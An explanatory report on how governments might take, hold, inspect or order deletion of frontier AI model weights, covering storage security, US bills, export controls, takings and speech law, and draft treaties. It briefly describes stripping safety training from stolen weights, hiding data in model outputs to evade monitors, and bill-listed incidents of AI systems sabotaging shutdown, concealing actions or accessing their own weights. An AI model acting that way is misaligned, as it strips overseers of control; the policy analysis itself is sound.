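# Government custody of surrendered or seized frontier AI model weights

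## What it means for a government to hold model weights

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Custody of the weights means physical and legal control of a copy, and responsibility for keeping it secure. A government might want custody because officials judge a model too dangerous to leave with the company that built it, or because they want to test the model, use it, or keep it as evidence after an accident.

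### The file and its copies

Today's models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, explains that the weights are set during training. The model works through a vast number of examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

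A frontier model's weights are small enough to carry. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, at around one terabyte, the size of a trillion weights stored at one byte each. A pocket-sized drive can hold that much, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. The leading closed developers rarely publish the size of their models, so this figure is only a guide to theirs, but drives holding several times as much would still fit in a briefcase.

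Copying model weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector cannot detect the theft by checking the stored weights, as they could detect stolen uranium by weighing what remains. For the same reason, a government that wants to take a model away from somebody cannot do so just by obtaining a copy. Barnett adds that ordinary training produces many copies, because developers run instances of the weights on different chips and save numerous intermediate versions. Even a developer acting in good faith may struggle to list every residual copy, meaning every copy that remains outside custody.

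Running a trained model also takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett's figures are 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model and a single cluster of only a few to run it. Training pushes an enormous quantity of data through the network and repeatedly revises the weights, while running the model means processing one request at a time with fixed weights. The chips that run it need little more than enough combined memory to hold the file. A company with millions of customers still needs a great many chips, but a small group with one stolen copy does not. Most groups can't afford to train a frontier model, but that does almost nothing to stop them from using a stolen one.

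### What a thief gains

Most people use a frontier model through its developer's servers. The weights never leave those servers, as an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare noted in June 2026, so the developer can screen requests, watch for misuse, close an account or repair a fault for every user at once. None of these controls work against a thief who steals the weights and runs the model on private machines.

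Safeguards built into the model itself hold up little better. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that many safeguards are in the weights or in closely connected parts of the model. These safeguards travel with the stolen file, but whoever has the weights can train them further. Bengio and colleagues report that malicious users of open models can undo earlier safety training this way, or delete the surrounding code that blocks harmful requests. The thief can then pass on the altered version. Hosting sites can take down the copies they find, which stops casual users, but determined users will have kept their own copies.

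This evidence comes from models that developers released on purpose, but it readily extends to stolen weights, because a thief has the same kind of file and the same freedom to change it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though intruders had got into other systems at leading AI companies. The number of known thefts is only a minimum, because copying weights leaves the original in place. Insurance Journal (2026) reported growing concern among officials in Washington that AI companies must guard against insiders as well as foreign adversaries.

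A model's weights are worth guarding only for a limited time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If that gap holds, locking away a model keeps its abilities out of general reach for about that long, unless governments also restrict the release of open models.

### Six arrangements

A government can hold the file of model weights without being able to use it. Encryption scrambles the weights so that only someone with the right key, a short secret number, can read them. A custody arrangement therefore has to settle who has the file, who has the keys, who may run the model, and what happens to the developer's own copy. The table gives the usual form of six arrangements, though a statute or contract could change any of them.

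| Arrangement | Who has the file | Who has the keys | Who may run the model | Does the developer keep a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender: the developer hands the weights over, by choice or under a legal duty | Government | Government | Whoever the terms name, or nobody | Yes, unless the terms require deletion |
| Seizure: the government takes the weights without consent, under legal authority | Government | Government, if it obtains them with the file | Government, within the limits of the order | Depends on whether the order covers one copy or all |
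| Escrow: a third party holds a copy, or the keys to it | Third party, or the developer if only the keys are in escrow | Third party, or several holders of a split key | Nobody, under the escrow, until the agreed conditions arise | Usually |
| Preservation order: the developer must keep the weights unaltered | Developer | Developer | Developer, if the order allows it | Yes |
| Hosting for government use | Government, on its own computers | Government, perhaps with the developer | Approved officials | Yes |
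| Destruction | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | No, if the deletion was complete |

Two American bills propose very different arrangements. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. Under the text reproduced on congress.wiki, developers of advanced systems would have to surrender materials to the Secretary of Energy on request, and these may include the weights. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would instead require a developer to "preserve the model weights and telemetry" (automatic records of how the system ran) after an emergency order. Officials could check compliance by audit or on-site inspection, but the weights would stay with the company. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, already hosts a commercial model on one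 of its own supercomputers.

The last column matters because under surrender, escrow and hosting, the developer ordinarily keeps its copy, so the government's copy gives a thief one more place to look. Even a very secure government vault cannot make the model harder to steal while the same file remains on a company's less secure servers, though government custody can still serve other purposes, such as independent testing. Custody can reduce the risk of theft only if the developer's copies are deleted or protected as strongly as the government's. Deletion would require proof, convincing to an outsider, that no copy is left, and such verifiable deletion is in Barnett's words "an unsolved problem".

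### What a custodian has to achieve

A custodian has four aims: no theft, no tampering, no unauthorised use, and a record that lets outsiders check the other three.

Theft here means taking any copy, even a partial one, out of custody without permission. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to protect them from unauthorised access, release or theft. The accompanying Code of Practice specifies access controls, encryption, protection against misuse by insiders, and independent testing. It emphasises preventing unauthorised copying until the company publishes the model or securely deletes it. A government holding model weights would need all of these protections too.

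Someone with access to the file could tamper with the weights to weaken a model's safeguards or train in a hidden behaviour, and nobody could spot the change by reading through the numbers. The usual defence is a digital fingerprint, a short string computed from the whole file that changes if even one weight does. If the developer and the government both record the fingerprint at handover, either can later confirm that the file is the same. The fingerprint does not show that the model was sound when it arrived, or that the developer handed over the right one.

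Unauthorised use is harder to detect than theft or tampering, because the file need not move or change. An official with proper access might run the model for a purpose that nobody approved, or an agency might secretly use a model it had promised to lock away. Alarms for theft and tampering would not go off in either case. Because the custodian may be the one misusing the model, there should be a record, which the custodian cannot rewrite, of who opened the file or ran the model, when, and on whose authority. The outsiders who read it might be a court, a legislature, the developer or a rival state. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that custody enforced by hardware could give states a basis for verifiable commitments about how they deploy a model and who has access to it. This is still a proposal, and it conflicts with the habits of security agencies, since a record detailed enough to satisfy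 a rival would also reveal a good deal about how the weights are protected.

### A stored file and a running model

The difficulty of meeting these aims depends mostly on whether anybody runs the model. If nobody does, a custodian can encrypt the weights, store them on drives with no network connection, lock the drives in a guarded room and keep the encryption keys somewhere else. A thief would then need both the file and the keys. Nobody needs to touch the drives from one year to the next, so any visit to the room is worth investigating. The people who hold the keys remain a weakness, but requiring two or more of them to act together reduces it.

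Weights are harder to protect while the model is running. The chips need them in readable form to compute with them, the system needs some outside connection to receive requests and return answers, and engineers need access to maintain the machines. Commercial practice increases the exposure. *CloakLM* (2026), a study of how to protect models while they serve users, describes companies running them on mixed hardware, rented chips and shared data centres in many locations. The same unchanged file serves millions of requests, which gives an intruder a stable target. Training usually takes place on more uniform clusters under tighter control.

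Two recent breaches affecting Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, show how these dependencies fail. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that someone used the firm's internal credentials to get into customer accounts, and that the intrusion affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of them. Then, on 24 October, an intruder breached an outside cloud provider that hosts the firm's machines. Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and nothing in the article points to the theft of a finished frontier model. But anyone who runs models for others depends on internal credentials and suppliers, the two routes the intruders used.

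A government agency could avoid much of this by running the model in one building, on its own machines, for a small number of users. It would also have classified intelligence about likely attackers, which AI companies lack, as Bengio and colleagues note. But *AI Security Priorities* counts protecting weights against the most capable adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. RAND, an American research organisation, reserves the top of its scale, Security Level 5, for defences meant to withstand such adversaries. Unlike weights on a disconnected drive, a running model may also be a threat itself. The European Code of Practice requires developers to guard against a model copying itself out of their control, and the Kill Switch bill lists a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control.

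Storing weights is easier than running the model, but storage alone serves few purposes. Officials must run a model to test it for dangerous abilities, and investigators will probably need to run it to learn why it caused an accident. A government that asks for weights in order to evaluate them therefore has to plan for running the model from the start.

### The missing case

No government is publicly known to have taken a dangerous model from its developer and locked it away, whether by surrender or by seizure. The nearest event, in June 2026, concerned access to two models. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) recounts that a US directive of 12 June barred people who were not US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that the company suspended both models for everyone a day later. The Commerce Department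 lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. The episode shows that a government can get a model withdrawn within a day without taking its weights.

The lack of a public case is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments do not publish everything they arrange with developers. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had still not released its framework for government access to new models in October 2026. A classified transfer of weights could have happened without any public trace.

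With no actual case to study, this section relies on other kinds of evidence. Statutes, bills and treaty drafts show what powers governments have or want. Threat analyses and engineering designs help in judging whether a government could keep weights secure, though most of the designs have not been built. Governments have some direct experience running commercial models on their own computers, but officials wanted to use those models and nobody had judged them too dangerous to release. States have a longer record of keeping other dangerous things, including nuclear material, smallpox virus and hacking tools, and agencies have learned from betrayals by their own staff. Whether a state should hold such power at all is partly a political judgement, which even perfect security would not settle.

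## National laws and bills that could bring weights into government hands

A law or official order can put a model's weights in government hands, restrict what the developer does with them, or open the model to inspection while the developer keeps the weights. Most measures that American and European officials have adopted or proposed for frontier AI only restrict developers or allow inspection. One American bill would plainly put weights in government hands, but it has no rule about what happens to them afterwards. In public debate, people often call all of these measures "nationalisation". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the term can obscure more precise questions about who has custody, who may release a model, who controls access, and who makes the final decisions.

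### A Senate bill that would move the file

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Secretary of Energy would run a testing programme for these systems, and developers would have to hand over the materials needed for it on request. The secretary could ask for the code, the training data, the weights, the interface engine or other implementation, and detailed information about the model's design and training. With all of these, the department could run the model without the developer's help and could probably train it further.

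Anybody who starts a training run for such a system would count as a developer and have to supply the weights if the secretary asked, even with no plan to release the model. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. A year's refusal would cost at least $365 million, roughly what it costs to develop a leading model.

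The developer would have to surrender the file, as officials would get no power to enter a data centre and seize it. The secretary may ask only for what the testing programme needs, and it would be hard to argue that testing requires denying a developer access to its own model. The developer would keep its own copy.

The bill has no rules on how the department should store the weights, how many copies it may make, who may handle them, or when it must return or destroy them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill has no provision for the files the department had collected by then. The department would have to develop "recommended containment protocols", but these address the risks that testing finds in the models, not the security of the department's own copies.

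Other federal law fills part of the gap. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires agencies to protect their computer systems in proportion to the risk, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without authority. Congress set stricter rules for seized files in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A court that orders the seizure of stolen trade secrets under that law must take custody of the material and secure it against physical and electronic access. The court must keep any storage device off all networks until a hearing, unless both parties consent. Congress could easily add a similar paragraph to S. 2938, though rules designed for commercial disputes would not by themselves stop a foreign intelligence service.

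The bill would require the secretary to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. It defines this as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Congress would have to act on these options, whereas the duty to hand over weights would apply as soon as the department set up the programme, which it would have 90 days to do.

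### A House bill that would leave it with the company

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The US House of Representatives bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order after determining that a covered incident had occurred. These incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its actions from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The order could require anything from suspending one user to shutting down the whole system. The company would have to preserve the weights and telemetry, notify users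 as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department's checks could include an audit, an inspection or "other forensic review". The maximum penalty for breaking these emergency rules would be $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would then have five days to decide. If the secretary did not respond, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so the model could be offline for a week during this internal appeal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

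The bill does not specify how long a model must be preserved or provide a procedure for ending the duty, so a company might have to spend years storing a model that had killed people or resisted shutdown. It sets no security standard for the preserved copy and does not require anyone to record the copy's digital fingerprint. It also does not specify whether inspectors may take a copy away. A forensic review might require one, and the secretary could subpoena documents, but it is unclear whether a court would count model weights as documents.

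The definitions leave out some dangerous models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, but the July 2026 breach that prompted the bill began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could have asked for the weights of that model if its training was large enough.

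Neither bill is law. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. The Kill Switch bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair that month, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

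### Export controls that restricted two models

The Commerce Department did not need a new statute to act against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its 12 June 2026 directive to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. This one was unprecedentedly broad because it covered every foreign national in the world, including those living in the United States.

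Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., gave no details of the security concern, and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but maintained that the weaknesses it had been shown were minor and that other public models could also find them. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders had little evidence to check it against because the government's evidence was secret.

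The government lifted the restrictions in stages. A letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), ended the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities. In the same letter, the government noted that Anthropic had committed to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases". Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a further letter on 30 June lifted the controls on both models. Access returned on 1 July.

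An export licence governs where an item may go and who may receive it, so the letter gave the department no right to take possession of the weights. The letter's legal basis was doubtful even as a restriction on use. Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three published advisory opinions from the department's export bureau treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and that a bill then before Congress would have added the power to control it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

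Export law gives the Commerce Department stronger authority over a model's weights than over access to the model as a service. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to treat sending a prompt and receiving an answer as a release of the technology, because the user never sees the weights. Giving a foreign national the weights probably is a release. Export law could therefore stop a developer from sending its weights abroad or giving a foreign engineer access to them. That would help contain a dangerous model, but it would not improve the security of the copy in the developer's own data centre.

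Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law required no such review, as S&P Global (2026) reported. A custody order issued just as quickly and without that review would put a model in government hands before anyone had checked that the government could store it safely.

### Inspection by agreement and by demand

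Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

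The order provides for "access" but does not mention transferring weights. A developer could presumably comply by giving officials accounts on its own servers. Although the order demands less than S. 2938, it makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, none of which appear in the bill.

The order expressly states that it does not create any mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June export controls nonetheless turned the framework into a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Mayer Brown's account lends this some support. On 26 June another developer, at the government's request, limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The developer had good reason to agree, having just seen a rival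 lose two products overnight. So far the pressure has produced early access and staged releases, but there is no public sign of any transfer of weights.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model without the company's agreement. The Commission can do this when the information a company has supplied does not settle whether the company is complying, or when the Commission needs to investigate systemic risks at European level. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access through the programming interface that customers use or through other appropriate technical means, including source code. The request must give the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. Since August 2026 a company that refuses has risked a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

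Article 92 does not mention weights, and lawyers could argue over whether "other technical means" includes delivery of the weight file. The purpose of the power suggests that it does not, since evaluators can learn a great deal through an interface and could examine the weights under supervision on the developer's machines. If an evaluation finds a serious risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall takes the model off the European market but leaves the file with the company.

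### The Defense Production Act threat

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote for factories during the Korean War. The act lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts that national defence requires. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted those limits removed. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that officials were considering using the act. A senior official said the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards.

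Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that what the Act could achieve depends on what the government demands. The power to make companies fill government orders first is well established. Two broader powers, to make a company accept a contract and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities", are largely untested, and presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model on new terms, it could argue that the product was unchanged. Requiring Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards would look much more like ordering a new product, which the statute does not clearly allow.

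Both demands concerned the use of the model, and neither required Anthropic to give up its weights. A government lawyer could argue that a copy of the weights is a material that the president may allocate, but the Act's history weakens that argument. The original 1950 law had a separate title for requisitioning property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. This suggests that lawmakers saw taking property and directing contracts as different powers. Rozenshtein also points out that the Biden administration had used the Act's information-gathering provisions to make AI companies report on their training and their weights. Those reports did not give the government the weights themselves.

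The threat to force Anthropic to supply its model lasted less than a week. Lawfare reported that by the Friday deadline the administration had apparently dropped it and turned to designating the company a supply-chain risk and banning its products across government. Under the extension then in force, the Act ran only through September 2026, so a later order would depend on Congress having renewed it.

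### What a seizure would need

No American statute provides specifically for seizing a dangerous AI model, and a 1952 precedent limits a president's power to seize one without a statute. President Truman had ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. To seize a model, the government would have to use powers meant for other purposes, most likely criminal law.

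A search warrant is the quickest route. A judge issues one when investigators show probable cause that they will find evidence of a crime, contraband, or property used to commit a crime. The federal rules let agents seize or copy electronic files, examine them later and keep a copy, though the owner may ask the court to return seized property. A warrant would suit an investigation into a model's part in a cyberattack, but it is much less suited to a model that is only dangerous, because building such a model is not a crime. If agents only copy the weights, the company still has the model.

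Forfeiture goes further by transferring ownership to the government permanently. In a civil forfeiture case, the government sues the property itself and must show that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime. If prosecutors argue that somebody used the property to commit the crime, they must prove a substantial connection. Federal law protects innocent owners, including those who did not know of the offence or who did what they reasonably could to stop it once they found out. A developer would therefore have a strong defence if a customer had misused its model, but not if the developer itself had broken the law. The Supreme Court held in *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996) that the government owes no compensation for property it lawfully forfeits.

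Remaining copies of the weights would also be a problem for both procedures. Some may be on machines in other countries, where an American court's power depends largely on its authority over the company.

### Compensation for taken weights

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Lawyers would first argue about what property a developer has in its weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights may fall outside copyright because they are produced by a mathematical process rather than written by a person. Trade secret law is a stronger basis for a property claim. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that it protects weights as long as they stay secret, and that the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*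 (1984) that trade secrets count as private property under the Takings Clause.

Courts then ask how much the government has taken. A rule that eliminates all economic use of the property may be a taking without further inquiry. Otherwise judges weigh the loss of value, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. There are few cases on trade secrets. Musser finds one decision, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking them. The statute was a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why it should be struck down.

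Under these tests, the compensation owed to a developer would vary enormously with the form of custody. If the Energy Department tests a copy and keeps it secret, the developer loses little, because it keeps its trade secret and can still sell access. If the government takes the weights and makes the developer delete its own copies, the developer loses everything it could earn from them. The arrangement that best protects against theft is therefore also likely to be the most expensive. A leak from the government's store would cause another kind of loss, because publication ends a trade secret. *Monsanto* does not settle whether the government would owe compensation for a theft it merely failed to prevent.

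A bill's wording can affect a company's chance of winning compensation. In *Monsanto* the company had a claim for the period in which the statute promised to keep its data confidential. S. 2938 makes no such promise, which may help the government in court but is a reason to worry about security. Musser recommends giving companies a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration, because the Massachusetts law was struck down partly for lacking one. Neither S. 2938 nor the Kill Switch bill provides one. The government may sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, and it could invoke that exception, but no court has applied it to a frontier model.

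Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 that the federal government take half the stock of the major AI producers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that this would violate the Takings Clause. Owning stock would give the government a say in how a company guards its models, but the weights would stay on the same servers.

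### Whether weights are speech

Developers could also invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech. The argument goes back to the 1990s, when the State Department used export rules to stop Daniel Bernstein from publishing the source code of an encryption program. An essay in Lawfare recounts that an appeals panel found the code expressive enough for protection. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the court could rule. The opinion has no legal force, but other courts have cited it widely. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

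The comparison between weights and source code is weak, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while nobody writes weights or can learn much by reading them. A different essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show a compelling purpose and use the narrowest means of achieving it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless.

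The argument has little force against a duty to give the government a copy, since the developer can still publish whatever it likes. It is much stronger against an order that removes every copy or forbids a developer to release open weights, because judges are especially suspicious of bans imposed before publication. Even then, preventing mass casualties is about as compelling a purpose as a government can offer. The government would find it harder to show that nothing milder would have worked, and a developer could point to the Kill Switch bill's preservation order as an alternative.

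### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has repeatedly required companies to destroy models rather than take custody of them itself. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The agency alleged that the company had misled users about the feature and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with them, and officials never took a copy.

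Similar settlements followed. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, agreed to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully. Later that year the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the images used in its facial recognition system and the algorithms developed from them.

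In these cases, the agency sought to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had or used. It did not have to show that a model was dangerous. Because the companies settled, no court tested how far the remedy extends. The models were also small and specialised, so a frontier developer would have far more to lose and far more reason to contest the remedy.

Deletion leaves the government with nothing to guard or misuse. It also destroys evidence, because investigators can no longer run the model to learn why it failed. An agency that wanted a model destroyed after a Kill Switch order would first have to get the preservation duty lifted, and the bill provides no way to do that. The Everalbum order required the company to confirm the deletion in writing, which may be enough for a photo app company with little reason to risk a false statement. A secret copy of a frontier model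 is worth far more, and written confirmation does not help outsiders find one.

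## Treaty proposals and the problem of proving deletion

A regulator may accept a company's written confirmation that it has deleted a model, but a rival government would want far more proof, because its own security would depend on the deletion and it could not search the company's offices. Researchers have drafted several international arrangements for dangerous AI, though no government has adopted any. The drafts cover the prevention of new models in detail but contain very little on what should happen to existing ones, largely because nobody knows how to prove to an outsider that a model is gone.

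### What one draft treaty does with existing models

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty of 15 articles. The treaty would be led by the United States and China and is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill. The two countries would form an executive council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body would do the routine checking.

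The articles do not require anyone to delete, surrender or lock away a model that exists when the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above the limit in mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of them, so the draft does not ban their use. It caps further training of an existing model at 10^23 operations, so owners could keep and run their models but not improve them much.

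This leniency rests on a judgement that running the models of August 2025 would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have advanced a good deal since then, and in June 2026 the US government considered two of them risky enough to restrict overnight. Scher and colleagues accept that if a finished model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which would be more invasive.

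The draft would put some new weights in international hands. Governments would have to report any training run above 10^22 operations before it starts. The technical body could then ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. The draft contains little on security beyond a promise that the body will "maintain robust security practices". One article bars countries from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but another requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. The first, narrower rule presumably covers weights, but negotiators would need to make that explicit before either country handed any over.

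### Why nobody can prove a deletion

Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, gives several reasons why proving deletion is infeasible. Suppose a developer honestly wants to destroy a dangerous model and has to convince a rival state that it has done so. It would start by listing the many copies that training leaves on different chips and drives. The list would have to include checkpoints, since a late one may be almost as capable as the finished model. Inspectors could watch the developer shred every listed drive, but they would not know whether it had left any off the list.

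The developer might then produce logs showing that no other copy ever left its machines. Barnett objects that even tamper-proof logs kept throughout training would not prove that no other copy exists. Chips give off physical signals as they work, and a skilled attacker may be able to reconstruct the weights from those signals without making a transfer that the logs would record.

Data can also leave inside legitimate traffic. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how small rounding differences make a model's outputs vary unpredictably, which lets a dishonest operator hide information in them. Statistical checks can limit this leakage but cannot eliminate it. The paper demonstrates a stricter check, in which a verifier reproduces the output bit for bit. That could close the gap for work the operator declares, but someone may have copied the weights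 before any monitoring began.

The developer is also the party best placed to cheat, because its engineers already have physical access to the machines that a foreign intelligence service would have to break into. Barnett expects extracting weights from secure hardware to be much easier for a developer than for an outsider. A government running its own AI project would have the same advantage and would also control the local police.

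Even an honest state therefore can't prove that it kept no copy. A rival that can't rule out a hidden copy might keep a dangerous model of its own as insurance. Informants could reduce the doubt, and the draft treaty offers them asylum and protection from retaliation, but a copy could exist even if no employee reports one.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt frontier development. The argument that nobody can take back a finished model suits that position, but it depends on how files and chips work, so a reader who thinks the risk of extinction is tiny has just as much reason to accept it.

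### What a surrendered copy shows

Surrendering a model to a government also does not prove that the developer kept no copies. The government can check the file's digital fingerprint, run the model and confirm that its abilities match the developer's description, but the results would be the same however many copies the developer had kept. Inspectors cannot check for missing copies against a known total, because a model has no fixed number of copies.

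Surrender works better within a country than between countries. A government can question a company's staff under oath, search its offices and prosecute executives who lie, and the threat of prison would probably deter most companies from hiding a copy. A rival government can do none of this, and surrender may even make things worse from its point of view, because it gives a company's model to a state with an army and an intelligence service.

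### Never training the model

Barnett's preferred answer is to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model in the first place. Training is easier to police than use, as the limits in the draft treaty illustrate. The treaty would not require monitoring of clusters with 16 or fewer Nvidia H100 AI chips. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training, but its combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes can hold the weights of the top open models. A group could therefore run a frontier model on unmonitored hardware, even though it could not practically train one there.

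A training ban requires states to declare their large clusters and accept monitoring inside them, but it does not require them to trust a rival's claims about a secret file. The ban works only while training needs many chips, and Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The draft treaty therefore also restricts AI research, which would be harder to verify. A ban also cannot address dangerous models trained before it took effect.

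### Monitoring the hardware

Governments could instead assume that hidden copies exist and try to deny them the hardware to run on. Inspectors would look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording timestamped fingerprints of all traffic into and out of a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for all that traffic.

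This could give a rival good evidence about a declared data centre, but the method deliberately excludes undeclared computers, which is where a cheat would run a hidden copy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits, including a group for finding covert projects. These are less likely to work on smaller projects. Scher and colleagues think a cluster of 10,000 chips would be relatively easy to find, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that if a dangerous model could run on consumer hardware, governments probably could not control all of that hardware.

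Monitoring is therefore the most demanding option for states. They would have to find nearly every capable cluster, including those on military bases, and trust the monitoring equipment to withstand tampering by another state. When monitoring cannot give enough assurance, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. That would be convincing, but the owner could not use the hardware at all.

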